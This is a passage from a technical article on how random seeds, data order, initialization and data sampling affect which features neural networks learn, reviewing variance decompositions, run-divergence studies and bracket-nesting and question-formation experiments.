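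The threshold can itself depend on the amount of data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) predicts which feature a network will use from the number of bits needed to describe a rule and then the labels, given the rule's predictions. Let $L_1$ and $L_2$ be the bits that describe the rules based on a harder and an easier feature, and $h_1$ and $h_2$ the bits per example that the labels still require. The harder, more accurate rule gives the shorter total description once the sample exceeds

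$$N^* = \frac{L_1-L_2}{h_2-h_1}.$$

If two rules are 90% and 89% accurate, the better one saves 0.031 bits per example. If it also takes 100 more bits to describe, $N^*$ is about 3,200. In the paper's experiments, trained networks switched from one feature to another as the dataset grew. Making a feature less predictive of the label moved the switch to smaller datasets, and the paper concludes that the theory captures the main factors.

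A network trained on a small sample can favour the weaker feature either because it prefers simple rules or because of luck in the sample. The preference for simple rules favours the same feature in every sample, whereas the feature favoured by luck varies between samples, so a single dataset isn't enough to tell the two causes apart.

### An accident that every seed repeats

Suppose a researcher trains 100 networks, each with a new initialization and data order, on the same sample of 1,000 examples, and 95 of them learn the same feature. The architecture or training method may prefer that feature, but the sample may also happen to overstate the feature's accuracy, which would affect all 100 networks. Training more networks with new seeds would give a more precise estimate of the preference on this sample, but it wouldn't show whether the preference would hold on another.

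Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, give a formula for this problem. If individual runs have variance $\sigma^2$ and sharing some random choices gives them an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the mean of $k$ runs is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\,\sigma^2.$$

The first term vanishes as $k$ grows, but the second approaches $\rho\sigma^2$. Any number of runs on the same sample therefore gives an estimate no more precise than $1/\rho$ independent runs would. If the shared sample accounts for half of the variance, 100 runs give about as precise an estimate as two runs on separate samples.

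Bouthillier and colleagues observed such limits when they estimated average performance from up to 100 runs. When they varied only the initialization, the estimate was no more precise on any task than an average of two fully independent runs. With new splits of the data, it was as precise as an average of two to ten independent runs, depending on the task. When they varied everything except the hyperparameters (settings such as the step size), which they had tuned once, it was as precise as an average of two to 100. A set of 100 fully independent runs, each tuned separately, took 1,070 hours, compared with 21 hours for 100 runs that shared their tuning.

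For a fixed number of runs, training one network on each of 100 samples is therefore better than training 100 networks on one sample, unless new data are too expensive. Dividing an existing dataset is not equivalent, because each sample is smaller. Cutting 10,000 examples into ten samples of 1,000 raises the chance of misranking the two features in the first table from 1% to 23% in each sample.

The title of *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) refers to variation between models trained on different random draws of the data. A developer can choose a rule for selecting one of several models, but cannot control which data were drawn. The paper examines whether such rules resolve the disagreement between possible models or merely hide it. Fixing the seeds for data order and weight initialization has the same limitation, because it makes a result repeatable but does not make it representative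 of other samples.

### What bootstrapping measures

Researchers rarely have 100 fresh samples, so they often imitate them by bootstrapping, which means drawing examples at random from the existing dataset and returning each one before the next draw. A bootstrap sample as large as the original contains about 63% of the original examples, some of them more than once.

The gap between two features varies across bootstrap samples about as much as it would across fresh samples, but its average is the gap in the original dataset, not the true gap. Suppose the original 1,000 examples put the weaker feature ahead by 0.37 points, which is one standard deviation below the true gap of +1. About 61% of bootstrap samples will then also put it ahead. A researcher could tell from these samples that the ranking is uncertain, but would need new examples to find out that it is wrong.

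Bouthillier and colleagues compared other sources of randomness with bootstrapping. Their five tasks were fine-tuning BERT on RTE, fine-tuning it on SST, classifying CIFAR-10 images, marking the objects in photographs pixel by pixel, and predicting how strongly protein fragments bind to molecules of the immune system. For each source of randomness, they trained with 200 seeds while keeping all other sources fixed. They also did 200 runs with every seed fixed to measure numerical noise.

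Bootstrapping the data caused the most variance. Initialization usually caused less than half as much, about the same as data order. Half the variance corresponds to 71% of the standard deviation, so the figures can be put in percentage points for three of the tasks:

| | RTE | SST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the dataset | 2,500 | 68,000 | 60,000 |
| Test examples | 277 | 872 | 10,000 |
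| Accuracy | 66% | 95% | 91% |
| Standard deviation expected from a new test set | 2.8 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Half of that variance, as a standard deviation | 2.0 | 0.52 | 0.20 |

The last two rows come from the binomial formula $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n'}$, where $a$ is the accuracy and $n'$ the number of test examples. Bouthillier and colleagues found that this formula roughly matched the variation they measured by bootstrapping. The last row is therefore a rough upper limit on the usual effect of either seed, not a measurement of it.

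Each bootstrap run had a new training set and a new test set, made from examples left out of the training set. The binomial formula describes only the luck of a finite test set, and it accounts for most of the variation. Bouthillier and colleagues draw the same conclusion. The experiment therefore shows that performance depends strongly on the choice of data, but it doesn't show that a new training sample changes what a network learns more than a new seed does.

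The BERT results also depend on the scale of the classifier's random starting weights, which had a standard deviation of 0.2, ten times the usual value. According to the earlier calculation for the output layer, this gives some features a much larger random advantage at the start. With the usual scale, initialization would probably have had less influence.

### Separating the sample from the seeds

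Comparing how networks trained on different samples respond to the same test inputs removes the luck of the test set. Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, did this for networks with one hidden layer. Let $f(x)$ be a network's prediction for input $x$, $S$ the training sample and $O$ the randomness of optimization, such as the initialization. They split the variance into two parts:

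$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = \mathbb{E}_S\big[\mathrm{Var}_O(f\mid S)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_S\big(\mathbb{E}_O[f\mid S]\big).$$

The first part is the average variance between seeds on the same sample. The second is the variance between samples after averaging over all seeds, which more seeds cannot remove. For each width of the hidden layer, Neal and colleagues trained 100 networks, ten seeds on each of ten samples. On two image datasets, the variance between seeds fell as the networks became wider, once they had more than enough weights to fit the data. The variance between samples rose slowly and then levelled off, so most of the variation in wide networks came from the sample.

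Neal and colleagues call the first part "variance due to optimization", but it also contains the interaction between the seeds and the sample. Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, separate the interaction:

$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = V_S + V_O + V_{SO}.$$

If one averages the predictions of networks trained with each combination of $k_S$ samples and $k_O$ initializations, the variance becomes

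$$\frac{V_S}{k_S} + \frac{V_O}{k_O} + \frac{V_{SO}}{k_S k_O}.$$

Averaging over many initializations on a single sample removes the last two terms but leaves all of $V_S$. Averaging over many samples with one initialization also removes the interaction, but leaves all of $V_O$.

The interaction can be the largest term. *What Causes the Test Error?* (Lin and Dobriban, 2020) derives formulas for a two-layer linear network. The first layer is random and fixed, and it compresses the input to fewer dimensions, so some directions are lost completely. Only the second layer learns, using least squares with a small penalty on large weights. The formulas treat label noise (random errors in the training labels) as a third source.

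The table applies these formulas to a network that keeps 80% of the input dimensions, with label noise at 30% of the signal's strength and a penalty of 0.01. The left column has as many examples as trained weights, so the network can only just fit every example. The right column has 12.5 times as many examples.

| Share of the variance | 1 example per weight | 12.5 examples per weight |
|---|---|---|
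| Sample alone | 10% | 2% |
| Initialization alone | 9% | 86% |
| Sample and initialization together | 54% | 8% |
| Sample and label noise together | 12% | 3% |
| All three together | 16% | 1% |
| *Total variance (signal = 1)* | *1.47* | *0.18* |

In the left column, initialization accounts for 9% of the variance and the sample for 10% if only main effects count. If all of each factor's interactions count too, the figures rise to 79% and 91%, so either factor could appear to be the dominant cause.

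Earlier studies reached conflicting conclusions about double descent, in which test error peaks when a network can only just fit its training data and then falls again as the network grows, because of how they divided the variance between sources. In *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues (2020) split the variance in a fixed order that assigned the interaction between sample and initialization to initialization. They concluded that initialization and label noise cause the peak. Adlam and Pennington show that reversing the order would attribute the peak to sampling. When they split the variance symmetrically, the peak comes from the interaction, and averaging over either samples or initializations removes it.

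In the right column, by contrast, initialization causes most of the remaining variance. More examples reduce every effect that involves the sample, but they cannot restore the directions that the random first layer discarded. Initialization probably matters less in ordinary networks, where the first layer is also trained. Neal and colleagues trained both layers and found that the variance between seeds became small in wide networks.

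These formulas can't show how much data order matters, because the fitted second layer has a single best solution that does not depend on order. They also measure variation in predictions, which can have causes other than a choice between two features.

### Recent experiments

Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 vary both the data and the seeds. The seed experiment in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, for example, reshuffled one set of 200 million tokens, so its standard deviations do not include the effect of drawing a different set.

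*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) examines features directly, using digits whose colour is a shortcut for their category. Networks learned the colour quickly, and the digit's shape became dominant only later. Noise in the data could keep the shortcut dominant. The paper also varied the batch size and concludes that data noise and optimization noise together determine the balance between the two features. The experiment does not measure sampling luck, because it changed the amount of noise rather than drawing several samples with the same amount.

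*Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) comes closer to the required design. It studies agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. In each of three settings, the researchers trained a model for every combination of three separate batches of training data and eight seeds. Evaluating each model again gave identical results. The seed's main effect accounted for at most 10% of the variance, and the rest came from the choice of data and a residual. The paper concludes that reseeding is never the main source of variation and recommends controlling the data first.

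The 10% limit applies only to advantages that a seed keeps from one batch of data to another, so it doesn't show that changing the seed on a single batch has little effect. With one training run per pairing of seed and batch, the residual includes the interaction between them. It can also include most of the effect of data order, because the same seed produces unrelated orders for different sets of examples.

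Three batches are also too few to estimate the effect of the data precisely. If the effects of different batches are normally distributed, a 95% interval for their standard deviation extends from about half to six times the estimate, even without other noise. According to the paper, distinguishing two of its settings, whose scores differ by about 0.18, would take about 46 runs per setting. If all the runs in a setting used the same batch of data, averaging their scores would reduce the error from the choice of seeds but not the error from the choice of batch.

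## Why very different sources of randomness produce similar variation

In the growth model, each source of randomness affects a network by a different amount, depending on the step size, the batch size and the number of units per feature. But experiments that measure overall performance often find no such differences. The trained networks differ by about the same amount whether researchers change all the starting weights, only the order of the examples, or only the last digit of one weight. The usual explanation is that training is unstable and enlarges a small difference between two runs until they are as far apart as two independent runs.

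### One bit of one weight

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained ResNet-14, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs. For each source of randomness, they did 100 runs in which only that source changed. One source was cuDNN, a library for graphics processors whose rounding varies from run to run. In one test, this rounding changed the output of a single operation by 0.003%.

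They then held all these sources fixed and changed one randomly chosen weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313.

| What changed between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Test pictures on which two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Initialization | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Random cropping and flipping of pictures | 0.23 | 10.7% |
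| cuDNN rounding | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All four | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

The standard deviations have errors of 0.01 to 0.02 points, so they don't show whether initialization or data order matters more. In one pair of runs that differed by a single bit, the gap in accuracy was 0.18 points after one epoch, 2.3 after two and 10.4 after three. By the end of training, the gap had shrunk to about 0.1 points because both networks had learned the task well.

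A small language model behaved the same way. Two runs disagreed on 17.3% of predictions when only the initialization changed and on 17.7% when only one bit changed.

### How a small difference grows

Suppose two runs receive the same batches in the same order, but their weights differ by a small vector $\delta_t$. Subtracting one update from the other gives

$$\delta_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta H_t)\,\delta_t,$$

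where $\eta$ is the step size and $H_t$ is the Hessian of the current batch. Along a direction with curvature $\lambda$, each step multiplies the difference by $1-\eta\lambda$. The difference shrinks if $\lambda$ is between 0 and $2/\eta$, as in a gentle valley. It grows if the curvature is negative, as on a ridge, or if the valley is too steep for the step size. In the experiment by Summers and Dinneen, an epoch had about 98 steps. Growth of 20% per step would turn a difference of $5\times10^{-10}$ into 0.03 in that time.

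With the usual loss, a linear classifier's loss surface has no ridges, so it provides a control. When Summers and Dinneen changed one bit in linear models, no test prediction changed, and the final loss had a standard deviation of only about $10^{-7}$. In networks with one fully connected hidden layer, the same change produced a standard deviation of 0.28 percentage points in accuracy.

Growth at a constant rate is too simple a description of how real networks diverge. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of image classifiers that differed by a small disturbance and found that the distance between their weights did not grow exponentially over training. But the explanation requires only that the difference reaches its ceiling, the typical distance between independent runs, before training ends. A completely new initialization reaches that ceiling sooner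 than a changed bit does, but cannot exceed it.

### What a shared seed explains

Disagreement rates show how close two runs are to this ceiling. Let $D_{\text{ind}}$ be the disagreement between independent runs and $D_{\text{shared}}$ the disagreement between runs that have some random choices in common. The fraction

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{shared}}}{D_{\text{ind}}}$$

is the part of the variation in predictions that the shared choices explain. If a seed pushed the predictions in a consistent direction, runs that shared it would agree more often, and the fraction would be above zero.

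Jordan repeated the single-weight experiment with a different classifier and a larger change, multiplying one starting weight by 1.001. The table shows the formula applied to both sets of results.

| Network and data | Only difference between runs | Disagreement | Independent runs | Explained by what the runs share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-14, CIFAR-10 | Data order | 10.6% | 10.7% | 1% |
| ResNet-14, CIFAR-10 | One bit | 10.6% | 10.7% | 1% |
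| ResNet-18, ImageNet | One bit | 20.6% | 20.7% | under 1% |
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10, 128 epochs | One weight | 5.14% | 5.19% | 1% |
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10, short training | One weight | 7.0–7.5% | about 8.5% | 12–18% |
| Small network, MNIST (handwritten digits) | One bit | 0.30% | 0.56% | 46% |

In the second row, the runs shared their data order, their image cropping and all but one bit of their starting weights. These shared settings predicted almost nothing about which pictures the two networks would label differently. Neither seed has a noticeable main effect on individual predictions here, and the results of one pairing of initialization and order do not help predict those of a nearly identical pairing.

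The last two rows are exceptions. On the digits, which the network classified with 99% accuracy, changing one bit produced only about half as much disagreement as a new run. After short training on CIFAR-10, the runs had not reached the ceiling either.

### Variances that add up to more than the whole

If the four sources did not interact, the variances from changing each one alone would add up to the variance from changing all four together. In the ResNet-14 experiment, they add up to 3.2 times that variance. This is because each single-source variance includes every interaction involving that source, so an interaction between two sources is counted twice in the sum, and one between all four is counted four times. With $k$ sources, the sum can be anywhere from one to $k$ times the total variance. It approaches $k$ times the total when changing any one source produces almost as much variance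 as changing all of them.

Jordan found that one source of randomness alone produces almost as much variation as all of them together, but only after enough training. He gave initialization, data order and image augmentation (random changes to the pictures) separate seeds and did 4,000 runs for each condition. After 64 epochs, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.158 points when only the initialization changed and 0.160 when all three did. After four epochs, the figures were 0.38 and 0.45. After a single epoch, each source alone produced 25% to 40% less variance than all three together. Even then, the three separate variances add up to about twice the total, so the sources already interact strongly before any one of them can produce as much variation as all three.

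The seed experiment in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, described earlier, shows a similar overlap. Varying only the initialization reproduced 86% of the variance in the final loss, and varying only the data order reproduced 77%. With five runs per condition, the difference between these figures could be due to chance.

The same experiment also tested the two seeds by ensembling, or averaging the outputs of several models, which helps more when the models make different mistakes. Changing either seed alone gave most of the benefit, and data order gave slightly more than initialization, the opposite of their ranking by standard deviation. Each model used the same random data order in every epoch, which may have strengthened the effect of order because second-order effects can add up when an order repeats.

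### Image generators that stop short of the ceiling

In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) studied networks that turn random noise into images. They scored the networks with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a statistical summary of 50,000 generated images with that of real ones. Lower scores are better. Training adds new random noise at every step, so this noise is a third intended source of randomness, besides initialization and data order. They used 24 or 25 networks per condition and averaged each network's score over ten sets of images.

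| What changed between training runs | Standard deviation of FID |
|---|---|
| Initialization, data order and training noise | 0.438 |
| Training noise | 0.336 |
| Initialization | 0.294 |
| Data order | 0.221 |
| None of these (only rounding) | 0.047 |

The last row shows that a small disturbance does not always produce the full variation. Rounding differences between graphics processors occurred throughout training and moved the final weights apart by 5% to 6% of their length, but FID hardly changed. Part of the 0.047 comes from the random choice of images, which could contribute up to 0.038 after averaging over ten sets.

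These networks may have stayed close together. For comparison, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) found in *Deep Ensembles* that the final weights of image classifiers trained from two initializations were almost at right angles. If the two weight vectors are equally long, the distance between them is about 141% of that length. Alternatively, FID may hide many differences because it describes a whole set of images, whereas the disagreement rate compares individual predictions.

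The three single-source variances add up to 1.3 times the total variance, so Dufour and colleagues conclude that the sources overlap. The sum is weak evidence because each variance comes from about 25 runs and the excess is smaller than its standard error. Dufour and colleagues provide better evidence in a second experiment, where they trained networks with each of 10 initializations paired with each of 15 combinations of data order and training noise.

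For any two of these combinations, one can ask whether they rank the initializations in the same way. The average correlation between rankings was 0.36. In the model of the grid, the correlation between two columns is the initialization's share of the variance within a column:

$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_{ab}^2+\sigma_e^2} \approx 0.36.$$

The remaining 64% combines interaction and noise, which normally can't be separated. Here, repeated runs with fixed seeds show that rounding contributes little, and the random choice of images adds only a few percent. Most of the remainder, roughly 60% of the variance within a column, must therefore be interaction. The initialization that was best on average came first in only 5 of the 15 combinations.

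By contrast, a combination of data order and noise that worked well with one initialization worked well with another hardly more often than expected by chance. Initialization therefore had a moderate main effect on FID, while data order and noise had almost none and affected it through their interaction with initialization.

These results are not fully consistent. If order and noise have almost no main effect, changing only the initialization should on average reproduce nearly all the variance, but in the single-source experiment it reproduced 45%. That experiment used only one order and one noise sequence, which may have allowed unusually little variation.

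### When two runs can no longer separate

If training amplifies every small difference, one can ask how long it continues to do so. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained a network for $k$ steps, made two copies and finished training each with a different data order and different image augmentation. To find out whether the copies had ended in the same valley, they mixed the two sets of final weights, $W_1$ and $W_2$, in varying proportions. The error barrier is the largest rise in error along the straight line between them:

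$$\max_{0\le\alpha\le1} E\big(\alpha W_1+(1-\alpha)W_2\big) - \tfrac12\big(E(W_1)+E(W_2)\big).$$

They considered a network stable if the barrier was below two percentage points.

When the copies separated at initialization, the error halfway between them rose to the level of guessing in every network except a small one for MNIST. The larger networks became stable later:

| Network | Data | Point at which new randomness no longer led to a different valley |
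|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | Start of training |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% of training |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

Copies that separate later also have less time to move apart, which could have produced the same pattern. Frankle and colleagues therefore repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments, training every pair of copies for the full number of steps after the split, and the results did not change.

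For ResNet-20, 3% of training is 2,000 batches, or about five epochs. The initialization and the order of these first batches together determine which valley the network ends up in. The order of the remaining batches can still change the network, but only within that valley.

Altıntaş and colleagues measured more precisely how large a disturbance must be to create a barrier between two copies of a network. They gave both copies the same batches and disturbed one copy's weights once. At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough in ResNet-20. After 0.5% of training, small disturbances had much less effect. Halfway through, creating a barrier took a disturbance about 10% as large as the initial weights.

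The researchers tested whether the two copies had learned the same function with their neurons in a different order, which is possible because swapping two neurons and all their connections changes the weights but not the output. They rearranged the neurons of one copy to match the other as closely as possible, and the barriers did not shrink. Copies with higher barriers also had less similar internal representations. Both results suggest that the copies had learned different functions.

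A longer warm-up (the initial period when the step size gradually rises), larger batches and a wider, shallower network made training more stable. Weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, and the Adam optimizer made it less stable. Even with a wide network and a warm-up ten times as long, disturbances at initialization led to barriers.

Pretrained networks withstood far larger disturbances than randomly initialized ones, but more pretraining did not always help. On two of the five tasks, BERT was least stable after the longest pretraining. In one experiment, the language model OLMo also became less stable with longer pretraining. On a poster about the same work, Altıntaş and colleagues report that extra pretraining made one type of image model ten times less stable.

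Averaging the weights of separately trained models can also indicate whether they are in the same valley of the loss landscape. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, averaging the weights of separately pretrained language models produced a model that did little better than guessing on standard tests. When separate runs continued from the same pretrained model, the average slightly outperformed an ensemble. We would expect both results if the models trained from scratch were in different valleys and the others were in the same one.

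### Variation within a valley

Another result from Summers and Dinneen seems to conflict with the finding that networks become stable so early in training. They trained ResNet-14 with all randomness fixed for some number of epochs, then let one source vary. Even when they waited for 50 of the 500 epochs, the final accuracy varied almost as much as when that source varied from the start. The variation declined only gradually as they waited longer, whereas one might expect a sharp drop if the critical period ended after 3% of training.

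The experiments measure different things. Networks in the same valley can still classify some pictures differently, which is enough to make their test accuracy vary. Variation in accuracy can therefore persist long after a network has settled into a valley. The two studies used different networks and step sizes, so comparing them does not show exactly how much of the ResNet-14 variation arises within a single valley.

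The scores of image generators also keep changing relative to one another during training. Dufour and colleagues ranked networks of four sizes by FID after 200,000 steps and again after two million, and the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.39 to 0.61. The standard deviation stayed around 1% to 2% of the average score, and larger networks did not have consistently smaller variation. A seed that scores well early in training may therefore lose its advantage even though the overall variation between seeds hardly changes.

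### Why studies rank the seeds differently

Studies disagree about whether initialization or data order has more influence. Jordan reports that Fort and colleagues found that data order caused less disagreement between image classifiers than initialization did. He also reports that *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues, 2021) found that fixing the initialization reduced disagreement but fixing the data order did not change it. He cites Bouthillier and colleagues as finding that data order has more influence, although the two had similar effects in most of their tasks.

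The experimental design can cause part of the conflict. With only two seeds, one for the order and one for the initialization, fixing the order is the same as changing only the initialization, but this is no longer true with a third source, such as image augmentation. Fixing the order and letting everything else vary removes only the order's main effect, while changing only the order measures its main effect and all its interactions. A source can therefore seem unimportant in one experiment and important in the other. In the grid of image generators, for example, the order and noise had almost no main effect but a large interaction with the initialization.

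Fort and colleagues made their comparison with a learning rate (step size) below the best value. This could explain their ranking, since smaller steps average over more batches while two features compete and may also amplify differences less. Frankle and colleagues' results on pruned networks, which have had most of their weights removed, indirectly support this explanation. At the normal learning rate, a pruned ResNet-20 trained from its original starting weights was 3.2 points less accurate than the full network. At a tenth of that rate, it matched the full network trained at the same lower rate. Heavily pruned networks in their experiments reached full accuracy only when they were stable to data order and augmentation, so with small steps, the starting weights led these networks to the same valley regardless of the order.

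Jordan also tested learning rates, with 1,000 runs at each. A rate of 0.5 gave the highest accuracy and the smallest variation. Doubling it raised the standard deviation only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated true variance, which excludes test-set noise, increased fivefold. These runs show that the learning rate affects the size of the variation, but they can't show which source of randomness causes it because all the sources changed together.

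Short training explains why a single source sometimes produces less than the full variation. It does not explain why one seed ranks above another, because in Jordan's short runs each source produced less than the full variation when varied alone. The number of steps needed for a single source to produce the full variation also depends on the task. Even after 400,000 steps, no single source came close to reproducing the full standard deviation of the image generators' scores.

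Different measures can rank data order and initialization in opposite ways, even for the same models. Standard deviations and ensembles did so in the pretraining experiment, though five runs are too few to rule out chance. The census experiment by Ganesh and colleagues shows more clearly how a measure can make data order look more important, because its fairness score changed with the latest batches while overall performance stayed stable.

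When each source alone makes runs differ as much as independent runs do, a ranking of the sources mostly reflects measurement error, as with the difference between 0.23 for initialization and 0.25 for order in the ResNet-14 experiment. A real difference between sources can appear only if at least one of them leaves runs more similar than independent runs.

Saturation therefore best explains the studies that find no difference, and a low learning rate could plausibly explain the ranking by Fort and colleagues. The result from Bhojanapalli and colleagues is harder to attribute to one cause. A decisive experiment would train networks with every combination of several initializations and data orders, at several learning rates and training lengths, and apply the same measures to every network.

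### Similar accuracy does not mean equal influence on features

Two seeds can have the same effect on accuracy but differ in how much they influence which feature a network learns. If runs make mistakes independently, $\sqrt{D/2n}$ gives the standard deviation in accuracy for a disagreement rate $D$ on $n$ examples. With ten labels it gives an upper limit, because some disagreements are between two wrong answers. For the ResNet-14 runs, which had 10.7% disagreement on 10,000 images, the limit is 0.23 percentage points, and the measured standard deviations were between 0.21 and 0.26. Most of the variation could therefore come from borderline images that each run labels almost at random.

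Such disagreements can hide a feature that depends entirely on one seed. Suppose the initialization always determined which of two features a network learned, each was learned half the time, and the two gave different answers on 0.1% of test pictures. The average disagreement rate would then be only 0.05 percentage points higher between two runs with different initializations than between two runs with the same one, which is too small a difference to notice when the disagreement rate is 10.7%.

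Summers and Dinneen also compared the networks' internal representations at six layers. The similarity between runs was nearly the same for every source of randomness, and the sources differed most clearly after the first block of layers. This makes it less likely that the sources produce very different networks overall. But a similarity score averages over many properties of the input, so a small difference in how networks handle the few examples on which two features disagree can fail to show up in it.

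In the growth model, changing one bit of a weight has a much smaller effect than using a new initialization. Changing a weight from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313 shifts the logarithm of its size by less than one ten-millionth. In the earlier example with 250 units per feature, a new initialization typically changes the log head start by about 0.06. The bit could change which feature the network learns only if the features were almost exactly tied, so a new initialization could change the outcome in many more cases. The same network could therefore give unpredictable answers to borderline pictures and still learn the same feature from a given initialization almost every time.

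However, the model assumes that the two features grow separately and that small differences elsewhere in the network do not affect them. In the ResNet-14 example, a one-bit change shifted accuracy by ten points within three epochs. If two features are still competing at that stage, the amplified difference could also affect them and determine which one prevails. Neither the initialization seed nor the data-order seed would then have a consistent effect on the outcome.

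An out-of-distribution test can distinguish these possibilities. If runs that share an initialization agree more often than independent runs on inputs where the rival features lead to different predictions, then initialization has a main effect on which feature the network learns. Comparing runs that share a data order with independent runs tests for a main effect of order in the same way. Summers and Dinneen, and separately Jordan, varied one source at a time but used ordinary test data, so their results are compatible with either initialization or data order having more influence on the feature.

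## Experiments in which two rules fit the training data equally well

Researchers can make two rules fit a training set equally well by leaving out every example on which the rules disagree. They then test the trained networks on those examples to see which rule each one learned. This design removes the sampling luck described earlier, because no training sample can make one rule look more accurate than the other.

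### Counting brackets or checking how they nest

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* reports an experiment of this kind that also crosses the two seeds. Small transformers read a string of up to 40 brackets and answer "true" or "false". Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first $j$ symbols of a string of length $n$. The counting rule answers "true" if

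$$o(n) = c(n).$$

The nesting rule also requires that no bracket closes before it opens:

$$o(j) \geq c(j) \quad\text{for every } j.$$

Every training string satisfies both the counting rule and the nesting rule, like `(())`, or neither, like `(()`. The 1,000 out-of-distribution strings satisfy only the counting rule, like `))((`. Their correct labels follow the nesting rule, so a network that counts gets 0% and a network that checks nesting gets 100%.

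Each network made five passes through a training set of 200,000 different strings, in a different order each time. The data-order seed fixed all five orders. There was no dropout. The researchers used one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and three strengths of weight decay. For each of these 18 settings, they combined each of five initializations with each of three data-order seeds, for a total of 270 networks. All of them classified at least 99% of ordinary strings correctly.

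The researchers compared the seeds by measuring the range of out-of-distribution accuracy when only one seed changed. A range tends to widen with more runs. If results are normally distributed, three runs span 1.7 standard deviations on average and five span 2.3. The researchers therefore picked three of the five initializations at random, so that each seed had three values. This allows at most 54 ranges per seed, one for each combination of a setting and a value of the other seed. The ranges had similar distributions for the two seeds. Changing a seed often moved accuracy by at least 10 points, and the largest range for each seed was more than 90 points.

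As in the earlier grids, holding one seed fixed removes only that seed's main effect from the range. Similar ranges therefore suggest that the two main effects are about equally large, but both could be close to zero, with the interaction between the seeds causing nearly all the variation. The networks are public, so anyone can estimate the main effects from the complete 5×3 grids, although three data orders per setting give only a rough estimate.

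The growth model doesn't predict such a large effect of data order. In that model, a batch favours one feature through examples on which the features disagree, and the training data here contain none. The effect is possibly larger because the rules do disagree when they are only half learned. A network that counts only roughly will make mistakes on strings with almost equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and some batches contain more of these strings than others. Training may also amplify the second-order effects of data order, just as it amplifies a change to a single bit.

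Some of the variation may also reflect when training ended. By the paper's criterion, a network's out-of-distribution behaviour had settled if its accuracy stayed below 20% or above 80% for almost all of the remaining training. Only 53% of the networks met this criterion, so some of the large ranges may include networks whose behaviour was still changing.

### When depth and weight decay leave the seeds little to decide

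The networks' depth strongly affected which rule they learned:

| Layers (90 networks each) | Accuracy of exactly 0% (counting) | Accuracy of at least 90% (close to nesting) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 5 | 13 |

No one-layer network learned the nesting rule. With weight decay, all 60 learned to count, whatever their seeds. Without it, 12 of 30 learned to count, and the other 18 scored about 55% on the out-of-distribution strings. On those strings, the 18 networks answered "true" if the first bracket was an opening one, rather than applying a mixture of the two rules. They scored about 55% because about that share of the strings begin with a closing bracket. This shortcut would get only about three quarters of the training strings right, and the networks did not rely on it for ordinary strings. The paper suggests that the shortcut was left over from an early stage of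 training and that weight decay usually removes such remnants.

Weight decay favoured the counting rule in one-layer and three-layer networks but the nesting rule in two-layer networks. All 30 two-layer networks with the strongest weight decay scored above 50%. The number of attention heads made no significant difference.

The researchers also tried to predict which held-out networks followed the nesting rule, using only depth, width and weight decay. Given one network that followed the rule and one that did not, the prediction ranked the first as more likely to follow it 95% of the time. Across all 270 networks, the seeds therefore mattered much less than these settings. The seeds mattered most where a setting allowed more than one rule, as with three layers, where accuracy varied widely.

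The two rules also differ in how hard they are to learn. Networks often settled on counting by the time they had mastered the ordinary strings, but usually took longer to settle on nesting.

### Turning statements into questions

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, studied a similar choice in small language models that turn statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model can produce this question by moving the first auxiliary verb to the front (the linear rule) or by moving the main clause's auxiliary (the hierarchical rule). The rules differ on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", which the hierarchical rule correctly turns into "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" and the linear rule turns into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

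All the questions in the training data fit both rules. The models also had to copy statements, which could be centre-embedded or right-branching. In a centre-embedded sentence, a clause such as "who doesn't sing" interrupts the main clause. In a right-branching sentence, extra clauses come at the end, so word order alone is enough to match verbs with their subjects. Qin and colleagues kept the 50,000 question examples fixed and varied the mix of the two types among 50,000 copied statements. The mix changes how much a model gains from tracking sentence structure in the statements, but not how well either rule fits the questions.

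They trained 50 models on each mix and tested them on questions that only the hierarchical rule gets right:

| Right-branching share of the copied statements | Result on the test questions |
|---|---|
| 0% | Strong preference for the hierarchical rule |
| 1% | Much weaker preference |
| 10% | Stable runs split between 0% and 100% |
| 99% | All runs at 0%, following the linear rule |
| 100% | About 25%, following neither rule |

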